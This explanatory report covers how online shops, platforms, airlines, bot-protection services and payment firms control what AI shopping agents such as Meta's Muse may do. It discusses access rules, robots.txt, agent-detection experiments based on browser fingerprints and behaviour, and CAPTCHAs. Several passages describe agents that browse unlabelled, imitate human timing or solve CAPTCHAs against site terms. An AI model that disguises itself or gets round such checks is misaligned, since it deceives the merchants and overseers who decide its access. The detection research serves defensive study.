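# How online platforms and merchants control what AI shopping agents may do

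## How an AI agent buys something, and who can stop it

A shopping agent is AI software that carries out steps of a purchase for a person, from search to payment. Chatbots have recommended products for some years, but a shopping agent also opens the shop's pages, fills a cart and, if the person allows it, pays. Meta's Muse, released in the United States in September 2026, does this and also handles email, calendars and restaurant bookings. OpenAI has a rival called dots, Perplexity builds an agent into its Comet browser, and Amazon and Walmart run their own agents.

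Shops differ in how they treat AI shopping agents. Amazon blocked Muse the month it was released, while Walmart, Digiday reported, made a deal with Meta to let Muse shop there within limits Walmart set. Both shops had this choice because an agent's purchase passes through several companies' systems, and most of those companies can stop it.

The shopper gives the instruction and supplies the money. The agent provider, such as Meta or OpenAI, builds and runs the agent. The merchant sells the goods, on its own site or through a platform. A platform is a marketplace or store-hosting service that sets rules for many sellers, such as Amazon, eBay or Shopify. Many sites also hire a bot-protection service, such as Cloudflare, to screen visitors and turn away unwanted software. The payment firms are the shopper's bank, the card network and the processor, such as Stripe, that takes payments for merchants.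 One company can have several of these roles. Amazon is a merchant, a platform and an agent provider, and its Buy for Me feature shops on other brands' websites while Amazon keeps Muse off its own.

### Two ways into a shop

A browser agent is a shopping agent that uses a shop's ordinary web pages, often while logged in to the shopper's account. It loads a page, finds the search box or size menu, and clicks and types much as a person would. The shop's server receives requests from a real browser. If the agent has logged in with the shopper's password, those requests are also tied to a known customer with a delivery address and an order history. Unless the agent's provider adds a label, very little about the visit shows that software made it.

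*FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) measured how closely browser agents resemble human users by having seven agents and a group of people do tasks on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. Wang's own classifier caught all of them, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, so a shop can tell agents from people if it uses the right tools.

The other way for an agent to buy something is through an approved channel, an interface that a merchant or platform offers to agents in place of its ordinary web pages. The agent sends the merchant's system a structured message naming the product, and the system returns a price, delivery options and a total. The agent provider's app shows these to the shopper, and once the shopper confirms, the agent sends another message to complete the order. According to Search Engine Journal, the agent provider takes over the part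 of checkout that the buyer sees, while the merchant still processes the payment, ships the goods and handles returns. The merchant knows from the first message that software is placing the order, and it can design the interface to exclude any actions it does not want agents to take.

A single agent may use both routes. Muse connects directly to services such as Shopify and Ticketmaster, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, but it reached Amazon through the web store, where Amazon stopped it.

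### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy road-running shoes in size 9 for under $120. At this point, the only limits on the agent are the shopper's instructions and whatever its provider has built in. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Meta says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online. The merchant and the bank don't know about the $120 limit yet, so neither will enforce it.

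The agent then searches for products, and its provider strongly influences where it looks and how it ranks the results. On a shop's own site, the shop has that influence. Merchants and platforms can decide whether to open their listings to the agent, but if they make no choice, a default setting may apply. Since 15 September 2026, new domains that use Cloudflare have by default allowed search engines' crawlers and blocked agents on any page that displays advertisements, a setting that Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* described. The site's owner can change this setting, but a small shop that runs ads beside its listings and has never checked it may be blocking customers' agents without knowing it.

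On the product page, the agent checks the size, price and delivery date. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, can stop the agent here or at almost any later step. Muse has run into CAPTCHAs at Walmart, a Meta partner, which says it did not intend them to stop the agent. The property site Zillow has also admitted that its defences sometimes block agents it permits. The shopper cannot tell an accidental block from a ban, because the agent fails to buy the shoes either way.

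Putting the shoes in a cart doesn't commit anyone to a sale, but it can determine which company's agent completes the purchase. PYMNTS reported that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the cart and handles the sale.

Objections get stronger at login, because the account holds saved addresses, past orders and often a card. The shopper permits this step by giving the agent a password or by logging in and letting it continue, but the platform can still refuse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta replied that it stores them securely and that the agent can use them without seeing them. Banks have the same worry, with more at stake. JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, called shared logins "not secure" as a way for agents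 to move money, said the bank blocks them where it can, and warned that customers who share their credentials could be responsible for what an agent does. If the shoe shop lets people buy as guests, the agent can skip the login.

The merchant calculates the final total at checkout. If the shoes cost $112 and delivery costs $10, the order comes to $122, and whether that breaks the instruction depends on what the shopper meant by "under $120". A careful agent asks the shopper before ordering. The shopper's answer is an approval, a yes or no to one proposed action while the agent is working. Some platforms build this step into checkout. Shopify's checkout tools, for example, let compatible browser agents fill in details and submit an order after the shopper confirms, and return control to the shopper for any step that requires proof of identity.

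Payment involves the most parties. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for some subscribers in the United States, the agent presents the merchant, items, total and card, and the shopper approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, which replaces the card details with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the merchant charges the token. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

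After the shopper approves a purchase with a fingerprint, the bank and the card network still assess the charge, and the merchant's fraud software may decline or cancel an order that looks unusual. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) pointed out that users cannot count on a purchase until the merchant confirms it.

Other spending limits are less precise. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026). A $100 cap would stop the shoe purchase, and a $200 cap would let the agent spend $80 more than the shopper intended. In a Salesforce survey of more than 2,500 consumers in four countries, 36% of those who used a personal agent had set up a separate credit card for it, according to *Salesforce* (2026), in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Payment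 processors' limits can also affect agent providers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand for Muse was so high that Meta had to get Stripe to raise credit limits, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026).

If the shoes arrive and are too tight, the merchant's returns policy applies, whichever agent placed the order. With ChatGPT Wallet, the shopper also keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective pair. A tight fit is not a defect, so the shopper can probably rely only on the merchant's policy.

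The purchase goes through only if every party along the way allows it. A party can block the purchase without giving the shopper a reason, and may not even know it has done so.

### Entering, spending and wanting

People arguing about shopping agents often treat three separate questions as one. A different party answers each question, and a yes to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

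| Question | Who can answer it | How the shoe purchase could fail |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent enter? | The merchant or platform, often through a bot-protection service | The shop blocks the agent or shows it a CAPTCHA |
| May it spend this money? | The shopper and the payment firms | The total exceeds a cap, or the bank declines the charge |
| Does the shopper want this item? | The shopper alone | The agent orders trail shoes instead of road shoes |

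In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon argues that Perplexity's agent, Comet, breaks its access rules (a platform's or merchant's statements of which agents may do what on its site). Perplexity replies that its users have authorised the agent to act for them. Both can be true, because a shopper's permission for an agent to spend their money does not by itself oblige Amazon to serve that agent. The courts are still considering whether the law should oblige Amazon to do so.

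A payment token shows the merchant that the shopper approved a charge, but an agent blocked by the shop's firewall can't use it. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), where it asks websites to make sure they aren't accidentally blocking agents.

Whether the agent is buying what the shopper wants is the easiest question to overlook. Suppose an agent uses a shop that allows agents, stays under the $120 limit and pays with a valid token, but orders trail shoes the shopper didn't want. Neither the shop's bot detection nor the bank has a reason to block the order. If the shopper glanced at the order and approved it with a thumbprint, there is even a record of consent. Target's terms treat purchases that an agent makes on a shopper's behalf as authorised by the shopper, which makes the shopper responsible for the order even if the shoes are wrong.

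### How much agents buy

The largest figures in circulation measure sales influenced by AI rather than purchases made by agents. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that shoppers worldwide would spend $357 billion online in Cyber Week 2026, the days around Black Friday, and that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of that. Influenced sales include those where a person asks a chatbot which running shoe suits a half-marathon, then goes to a shop's website and buys the shoes themselves.

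Caila Schwartz, who leads Salesforce's research on shoppers' use of agents, gave a better guide to delegated buying. She told the Californian television station KTVU that one in five shoppers now begins a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have used an agent to make a purchase for them (*Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*). The 8% counts everyone who has ever done so, however much they spent. Salesforce's four-country survey gives a similar figure. In it, 31% of respondents had tried a personal agent, and 19% of those had used it at the payment stage, or roughly 6% of everyone asked.

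The third figure comes from Muse. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, more than 10 million people had started using it by late October 2026, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was $200. Multiplying the two numbers would not give Muse's total sales, because the 10 million includes people who have never bought anything through it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the total accurately. The State of AI Report's *agentic commerce* page, written ahead of the report's October 2026 edition, put sales that an agent completes from start to finish far below the "influenced" totals and noted that no major retailer published them separately.

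Agents' purchases are still a small part of online shopping, but very large companies are already fighting over them. The talks between Amazon and Meta about lifting the block on Muse suggest why. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that search results and advertising are two of the main issues. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, and an agent that goes straight to the right pair of shoes may keep its owner from seeing any ads. Meta also has money at stake, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete.

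Amazon's security complaints may still be valid. Stored passwords are a real risk, and a shop that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief's has good reason to be wary. But the company that decides whether an agent is safe enough to admit often loses money by admitting it, which raises the question of whether these private controls protect shoppers and markets or mainly the firms that hold them.

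## Written rules: user agreements, conditions of use and robots.txt

Platforms write their access rules for agents in their user agreements and in robots.txt files. Customers accept the user agreement, which eBay calls its User Agreement and Amazon its Conditions of Use, when they use the site. Robots.txt is a plain text file that most large websites keep at a standard address for visiting software to read. It may contain nearly the same words as the user agreement, but it is a list of requests to programs rather than a contract with a person.

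### Whom the rules bind

A user agreement binds whoever accepts it, and when an AI agent does the shopping, that is usually the customer. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), customers accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account or password. If an agent logs in with that password and breaks a rule, the customer is responsible, and Amazon may refuse service, close the account or cancel orders "in its sole discretion". It is less clear whether the agreement also binds the agent's provider, since a company such as Meta or Perplexity may never have accepted it in its own name.

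Customers who think a platform has treated them unfairly have limited ways to object, and few would pursue them over a cancelled $112 pair of running shoes. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in September 2026 that Amazon had replaced most court cases with individual arbitration, which a customer can begin only after 60 days of negotiation. eBay tightened its own arbitration clause in the same update that named shopping agents. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents* (Morton, 2026) compares the old and new versions and shows that eBay widened its ban on group claims.

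A robots.txt file lists programs by name, along with the parts of the site that each should leave alone. A program that follows the convention sends its name, called its user agent, with each request. A search engine's crawler, which copies pages in bulk, reads the file first, looks for its own name or a general entry, and skips the pages listed there. The file doesn't enforce anything, so a program that never opens it can still get the listed pages. To stop that program, the site's owner needs a firewall or some other tool that can refuse requests.

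### eBay and "human review"

eBay banned automated access long before shopping agents existed. Its old User Agreement prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of using the site "for any purpose" without eBay's express permission. In the version that took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, eBay kept those words and added examples in brackets. They are "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on a large language model, like today's chatbots) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

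The examples follow the word "including", so they don't narrow the ban. It covers an agent that asks its owner before paying, which is still an LLM-driven bot, and an agent that only compares prices, which is still an automated means of access. The text therefore bans browsing as well as buying. EcomCrew's *eBay Joins Amazon in the Great AI Shop-Bot Ban*, written for online sellers, concluded instead that agents may browse as much as they want and are only barred from buying. eBay may intend to enforce the rule that way.

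eBay hasn't defined "human review" in the clause, and the definition would matter a great deal if eBay ever treated review as a condition of entry. In the running shoes example, the shopper might read the listing, check the seller's rating and the total, and press the button. The shopper might instead tap "yes" on a phone notification while crossing the road, or might have given the agent a standing rule a week earlier to buy any suitable pair under $120 without asking. A person has reviewed something in each case, but the clause gives no way to decide which review is enough. The phrase also covers only "orders", although buyers in eBay's auctions commit by bidding.

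eBay would also struggle to check. If the shopper approves the purchase in the agent's own app, eBay's servers receive the same click whether the shopper studied the order or never looked at it. An agent provider could send eBay a record of the approval, but the clause doesn't ask for one.

Agents can be sure of access to eBay only if eBay gives permission. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* reported that OpenAI had permission because eBay was a launch partner in early 2025 for Operator, an OpenAI browser agent. The clause sets no criteria for other providers to meet to get permission. Engadget still listed the ban among current restrictions in November 2026.

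### Shopify's note to developers

eBay had put almost the same sentence in its robots.txt file in December 2025, as Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) reported. The wording closely resembles a notice that Shopify had added to its merchants' robots.txt files that July. Shopify's notice ruled out automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step".

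Shopify left out the word "human", so a provider could argue that a second AI program's check of the order counts as a final review step. Meta already has a similar program, Sentinel, which must approve whatever Muse sends online. Shopify also tied the review to payment, while eBay tied it to placing the order, so an agent that reserves an item to pay for on collection might break eBay's rule but not Shopify's.

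According to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025), the notice appeared on the sites of Allbirds, Brooklinen and other brands, and looked like an attempt to block agents. Shopify engineer Ilya Grigorik replied on X that the change did not "add or remove any rules". He described it as a comment for "curious humans", with a link to Checkout Kit, Shopify's tools for building its checkout into other apps. Programs that read robots.txt skip comments, so the notice could only influence a developer who read the file. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, also saw it as a message to people thinking of building automated checkout on top of Shopify merchants' sites.

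We can therefore learn little from the notice about which agents Shopify will serve. In September 2026, around the time Amazon blocked Muse, Shopify confirmed that Muse would be able to complete purchases through its platform.

### Amazon's conditions for agents

Amazon's rules are far more specific. Its Conditions of Use have a section on agents, which Amazon defines as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation. This definition clearly covers Muse and, read literally, also covers a browser extension that tries coupon codes at checkout.

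An agent on Amazon must include "Agent/" followed by its name in every web request. It must answer truthfully if Amazon asks whether it is a person or a computer. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing and browsing, solve CAPTCHAs, or get around any measure Amazon uses to control agents. A browser agent that encounters a CAPTCHA on Amazon should therefore stop or hand the puzzle to the shopper.

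Meeting all of these requirements does not give an agent a right to access Amazon's site. Amazon reserves the right to limit any agent at its "sole discretion", and an agent must stop accessing the site entirely if Amazon asks. Amazon's general licence for customers also excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". Agents compare products mostly by collecting listings and prices, so even a properly labelled agent could break the licence.

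Amazon's terms don't require a human to review an agent's purchases, and they apply equally to agents that ask their owners to approve every purchase and agents that never ask. The terms focus on letting Amazon know when an agent is present and turn it away. They leave the shopper and the agent's provider to settle how the shopper controls the agent.

The identification rule was still in the version dated 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Amazon has announced similar rules for businesses that sell on its marketplace. Their AI agents must identify themselves as automated, follow a separate Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks. The policy took effect in March 2026.

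### The block on Muse

Muse became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within a week of its release on 8 September 2026. After Amazon blocked it, shoppers who sent Muse there saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions.

Amazon said it had first asked Meta to exclude the store voluntarily, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. It also complained that Meta had not told it that Muse would visit, and that Muse did not identify itself. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reported that Amazon compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which usually have the agreement of the restaurants and airlines they deal with.

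These complaints match two separate parts of Amazon's terms, and Meta can resolve only one complaint on its own. It could meet the identification rule by labelling all of Muse's traffic. Amazon's request to stay away would still be enough, under the terms, to keep Muse out.

The block was technical, and Amazon could have configured its servers to refuse Muse without any clause about agents. The written rule gave Amazon a reason it could give customers for the block, and it may support a claim for breach of contract. That possible claim became more important after a federal appeals court vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity in August, in a ruling on anti-hacking law that Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) summarised for retailers. Amazon declined to say whether it would take legal action over Muse.

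Muse was not the first agent that Amazon stopped. According to NDTV Profit, it had earlier prevented Elon Musk's Grok Bot from placing orders.

Amazon may still give Muse access. Herrera reported in November 2026 that the companies had met several times and any deal would probably need the approval of both chief executives. Besides the loss of advertising, Amazon's executives worried about the quality of Muse's search results and a weaker relationship with their customers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said outside agents could have access if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

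Amazon does not state in its published terms what it would want in return for access, so a small agent provider could follow every technical requirement in the Agents section and still not know. A deal could at least meet Amazon's security concerns by giving Muse a direct connection that doesn't need stored passwords.

### United's ban on supervised agents

United Airlines went further than the shops and, on 11 November 2026, banned unauthorised AI agents from booking its flights. Its revised website terms require agents to have written permission before using the site or app. Its contract of carriage, the agreement that comes with a ticket, now prohibits agents from making, changing or servicing bookings. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the ban includes assistants that work under the traveller's supervision.

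Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* describes United's Digital Trust Center page, which lets customers use AI tools to plan trips and find fares but requires a person to make the final booking. United's rule is clear on the question that eBay left open, because a traveller who watches the agent fill in every field and approves the fare still breaks the rule if the agent makes the booking.

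United's ban also covers travel agencies. They may not use outside AI agents to book United flights for customers, and they need United's permission to use their own AI tools, according to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*. Unlike an online shop, which can usually control only its own site, an airline can also set conditions for other companies that sell its tickets.

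United reserves the right to cancel an agent's booking without notice, although it will honour those made before 11 November. The penalty is severe because a traveller may think the trip is settled and then lose the seat, whereas a shopper whose agent fails at Amazon has to buy the shoes in person or somewhere else. United would first have to detect the agent, and it has found few such bookings so far.

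United gave security as its main reason for the ban, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. It warned that agents could make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend a customer's air miles. It also pointed out that passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The passenger knows what is in the bag and the agent probably doesn't, which is a good argument against automated check-in but doesn't explain a ban on automated booking. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave a commercial reason: "I don't want to create another middleman."

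United's policy exempts ordinary browsers and accessibility tools. Published accounts of the policy don't make clear whether an agent that books flights for a blind traveller would count as an accessibility tool or as a banned assistant.

Southwest, by contrast, launched a ChatGPT plugin in October 2026 that lets customers search for and compare flights, then sends them to its own website to pay.

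### Which steps each company allows

Press reports often list written rules, commercial deals and test results together as "policies". NDTV Profit, for example, reported that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy. etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026), a German summary of CNBC's reporting, traced that finding to a check by Billions Network, a digital-identity company. The check showed what happened to agents on the two sites, but it can't show whether either company chose that outcome.

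The description is also incomplete in Gap's case, because Gap does sell through an AI service when it has approved the channel. Gap Inc. (2026) announced support for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases through AI services. PYMNTS's *Gap Teams With Google for Agentic Clothing Shopping* (2026) explained that shoppers can buy Gap's clothes inside Gemini without visiting Gap's website. Gemini uses product information that Gap supplied, and Google Pay handles the checkout.

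Walmart admits approved agents, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Target blocks some agents by accident, although its terms provide for purchases by agents, as Street's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent* (2026) points out.

| Company | Browse | Fill a cart | Buy | Condition, and where it comes from |
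|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Only agents that identify themselves | Same | Same | Agents must leave if Amazon asks; Muse is blocked (own terms) |
| eBay | Only with permission | Same | Same | eBay's prior express permission (own terms) |
| Shopify stores | Not covered, apart from a ban on scraping | Not covered | Only with a final review step | No "buy-for-me" agents (July 2025 notice in robots.txt) |
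| Walmart | Approved agents | Approved agents | Approved agents | Limits set by the customer (press reports) |
| Sephora | Selected tools | Unclear | Unclear | Sephora chooses the tools (press reports) |
| Target | Yes, with some accidental blocks | Unclear | Yes | The purchase counts as the shopper's own (own terms; outside test) |
| Gap | Yes | Unclear | Inside Gemini, but not on Gap's site | Approved channel only (company statement; outside test) |
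| Coach | Yes | Unclear | No | None known (outside test) |
| Kohl's | Restricted | Unclear | Restricted | Reports differ on how much it blocks |
| United | Not on its site or app without permission | No | No | Prior written permission, even for supervised agents (own terms) |

The cart column has the most gaps because companies write about site access and payment but seldom mention the steps between them. Shoppers often can't find out whether a shop allows an agent to fill a basket and leave the payment to a person, which is probably the safest way to use an agent.

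In a larger test of 200 websites, Human Forward found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026). As with Gap and Coach, the result doesn't show how many of those refusals were deliberate.

### Changing a platform's default

Sellers on Amazon and eBay work under the marketplace's rules for visiting agents, but a merchant with its own Shopify store can at least change the text of the rules. Shopify writes a default robots.txt file for each store, and the merchant can replace it by adding a template to the store's theme (the files that control the site's design). The merchant could delete the sentence about a final review step or write a stricter one.

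Shopify has since added agents.md, a file that describes a store to AI agents. Many merchants already had a file with a similar purpose, llms.txt, and some had put a lot of work into theirs. In *Llms.txt and agents.md*, a discussion on Shopify's developer forum, merchants and app makers described problems after Shopify began generating these files itself. One found that Shopify had replaced a detailed llms.txt with bare text and an advertisement for Shopify. Others said the redirects they used to serve their own versions had stopped working without warning.

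Several of them recovered their text by adding a template for llms.txt. Shopify then sent all requests for llms.txt to agents.md, which undid that repair too. A Shopify employee explained that agents.md was now the main file and that merchants could edit it through its own template. Developers complained that Shopify had not announced the change in its public log. One pointed out that merchants lose the edited file when they switch themes, and that stores with a separately built website, which use Shopify only behind the scenes, have no theme to edit.

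Merchants can change the default, but they have to notice it first and then keep checking that their version is still there. Many small shops won't do either and will keep Shopify's wording. Both files only provide information or make requests, so writing "no AI agents" in agents.md doesn't block any. Welcoming agents there also doesn't switch off the bot protection that may turn them away.

### Whether bots obey robots.txt

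Amazon has used robots.txt heavily against AI companies. In August 2025 it added six AI crawlers to the file, including ones from Meta, Google and Huawei, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). It later added ChatGPT-User, which Digiday described as the program that fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. ChatGPT-User is closer to a shopping agent than a crawler is, because it acts on a user's request, but it only reads pages and doesn't buy anything.

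For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's websites and tracked whether 130 self-identified bots complied over 40 days. The bots complied less as the instructions became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

The study measured bots that collect pages from a university, which involves no purchases, so its results don't apply directly to shopping agents. Crawlers visit thousands of pages for a company's own purposes, while a browser agent visits a few pages for a customer. The agent's provider can therefore argue that robots.txt, which was written for crawlers, doesn't apply to it.

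It is also harder to measure how often browser agents disobey. An unlabelled one sends the same user agent name as an ordinary browser, so researchers can't use that name to pick out its requests. For the same reason, a shop can't single it out in robots.txt. A line barring Muse works only if Meta has built Muse to read the file and comply. If, as Amazon says, Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon had to recognise it some other way before it could enforce its rule.

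## Recognising agents: bot detection and signed identity

A site can recognise an agent by looking for signs of automation in a visitor's browser and behaviour, or by asking agents to identify themselves in a way the site can check. Detection misses some agents and flags some people by mistake. Identification makes fewer mistakes, but it works only for agents whose providers choose to take part.

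### Signs of software

Every browser sends a site its name and version, its language settings and its network address. A script on the page can add the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Together these details make up a browser fingerprint. Fingerprints help sites spot bots because a company that runs thousands of bots tends to run them on similar machines. They help less with a browser agent on the shopper's own computer, because the agent's screen size, time zone and fonts are the same as those of the shopper's ordinary browser.

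Muse uses an up-to-date browser based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome. In a passage about advertising data in a launch-day engineering post, Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta publishes names for five of its other programs so that sites can recognise them, but not for Muse.

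A site can also study a visitor's behaviour with a script that logs the time of each key press, scroll and pointer movement. People tend to act slowly and unevenly, while the agents researchers have tested were mostly quicker or more regular. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, can combine dozens of such measurements.

### Two experiments

For *FP-Agent*, Wang ran each of seven agents 1,000 times on a test website, where they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source programs, Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions for comparison.

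Wang trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The classifier labelled each visit as coming from a person or from one of the seven agents. Wang scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. For an agent such as Comet, precision is the share of visits labelled "Comet" that came from Comet, and recall is the share of Comet's visits that the classifier labelled "Comet". F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

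The classifier scored about 0.82 using browser traits alone and above 0.99 using behaviour alone. It made no mistakes when it used both. The 0.82 probably understates how well browser traits would work for a shop that only wants to separate agents from people, because many of the errors confused Atlas, Claude and Browser Use with one another. These agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same computer. However, none of the students happened to share a fingerprint with an agent, and Wang warns that real customers might.

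Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran a smaller experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They sent six agents through seven web pages 30 times each, and had 30 people visit the same pages once. They recorded behaviour, the timing of requests, how each browser set up its encrypted connection, and the headers (lines of information sent with each request). Their classifier correctly classified every person and every agent run using behaviour alone.

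| Evidence the classifier used | F1 in Wang | F1 in Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser traits | 0.82 | Not tested separately |
| Encrypted connection | Not tested | 0.74 |
| Request headers | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 0.85 |
| Behaviour | Above 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Behaviour, on a task left out of training | 0.63 to 0.80 | Not tested |
| Everything combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
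| Everything combined, on a task left out of training | 0.93 to 0.97 | Not tested |

Cloudflare stopped only one of the seven agents in Wang's study, but Wang used the free plan, with its two controls for AI bots switched on, so the result is weak evidence about the paid service. The agent it stopped was Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of known bots and so probably identified itself. Cloudflare also refused some requests from servers belonging to Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. The result suggests that a small shop on the free plan could have expected Cloudflare at the time to stop agents that identified themselves and miss the rest.

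### Why a live shop is harder

Near-perfect scores on a test site may not carry over to a shop, where the pages, customers and agents are all different. When Wang trained the classifier on flights and forum posts and then tested it on shopping, its score from behaviour alone fell to 0.74. When flight booking was the task left out of training, the score fell to 0.63. Adding browser traits raised both scores to 0.97. This improvement may be partly due to the experiment's design, because the students did every task on their own computers. The training data therefore probably included their browser fingerprints, but it would not include those of a shop's new customers.

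The perfect score at Massachusetts is also partly due to how the test was set up. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last kind of page in all of their runs, while the researchers had asked people to visit every page. The classifier's behavioural measurements included which pages a visitor had opened, which gave it an easy clue that it wouldn't have in an online shop, where visitors follow no set route. All 30 people also used the researchers' laptop, so when the classifier recognised a person from the connection or the headers, it may partly have been recognising that laptop. When Kang and colleagues checked this by removing the details most specific to a device, the score for people based on the connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, although behaviour still separated everyone perfectly.

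Both classifiers also chose from a fixed list of visitors with no option for unfamiliar agents, but providers constantly release new agents and change old ones. Fullstory, which sells agent detection, reported in its post *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers. Game On* that its tool lost track of much of Muse's traffic around 16 October 2026 and had to be rebuilt.

Real customers are more varied than 56 students or 30 volunteers. Some use a password manager that fills in a whole address at once, and others dictate text or navigate with a screen reader. Neither experiment measured how often a classifier would mistake these customers for software. Neither covered visits shared by a shopper and an agent, for instance when the shopper logs in, lets the agent choose the shoes and then takes over to pay.

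Speed matters too, because a shop has to decide while the visitor is still there. Kang and colleagues' classifier scored just over 0.6 after three requests. Wang's classifier needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance. A minute would be soon enough to stop most purchases, but an agent that was only checking a price might have left by then.

### Most visitors are people

Even a very accurate detector will flag many people if agents make up a small share of visits. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits in a day, 200 by agents and 9,800 by people, and its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 198 agents and 98 people, so about a third of the visitors it flags are human.

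In general, if *p* is the share of visits made by agents, *t* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, then the human share of flagged visitors is

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

If agents made only 50 of the 10,000 visits, the same detector would flag about twice as many people as agents. The shop would gain most by reducing *f*, the share of people wrongly flagged. In the original example, if *f* fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000, people would make up about 5% of those flagged.

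A shop can't learn its own *f* from the experiments. The Massachusetts classifier wrongly flagged none of 30 people, but a detector that wrongly flags 10% of people would still have about a 4% chance of doing the same. At a 10% rate, the shop would flag 980 people along with its 198 agents.

How much these errors matter depends on what the shop does with the visitors it flags. If it only counts them in its statistics, the 98 mistakes do little harm. If it blocks them, it turns away 98 people and 198 agents, many of which may have come to buy something for a customer.

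Many sites seem to collect evidence of automation without acting on it. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser set-ups. Nearly half of the sites checked for signs of automation, but only about 15% blocked one of the set-ups and about 7% blocked each of the others. The browsers were collecting data for research, so these figures don't show how often shops refuse shopping agents.

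### CAPTCHAs and accidental blocks

A shop that is unsure about a visitor can show a CAPTCHA instead of refusing the visitor. Solving it would take most of the 98 people in the example a few seconds, but it may stop an agent from completing the purchase unless the shopper is there to solve it.

CAPTCHAs are also becoming a poor test of whether a visitor is human. Wang points out that some agents can solve them, although a site's terms may forbid this, as Amazon's do. A CAPTCHA may therefore stop an agent whose provider follows those terms and let through one whose provider doesn't.

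CAPTCHAs stopped Meta's agent Muse at Walmart, even though Walmart is Meta's partner. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, explained that sites built these defences against programs that try to defraud or hack them, and that shopping agents set them off too. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) included his explanation in its account of an investigation by The Verge. A commercial agreement doesn't solve this by itself, because Walmart's bot protection must also be able to recognise the partner's agent, and Meta had published no name for Muse.

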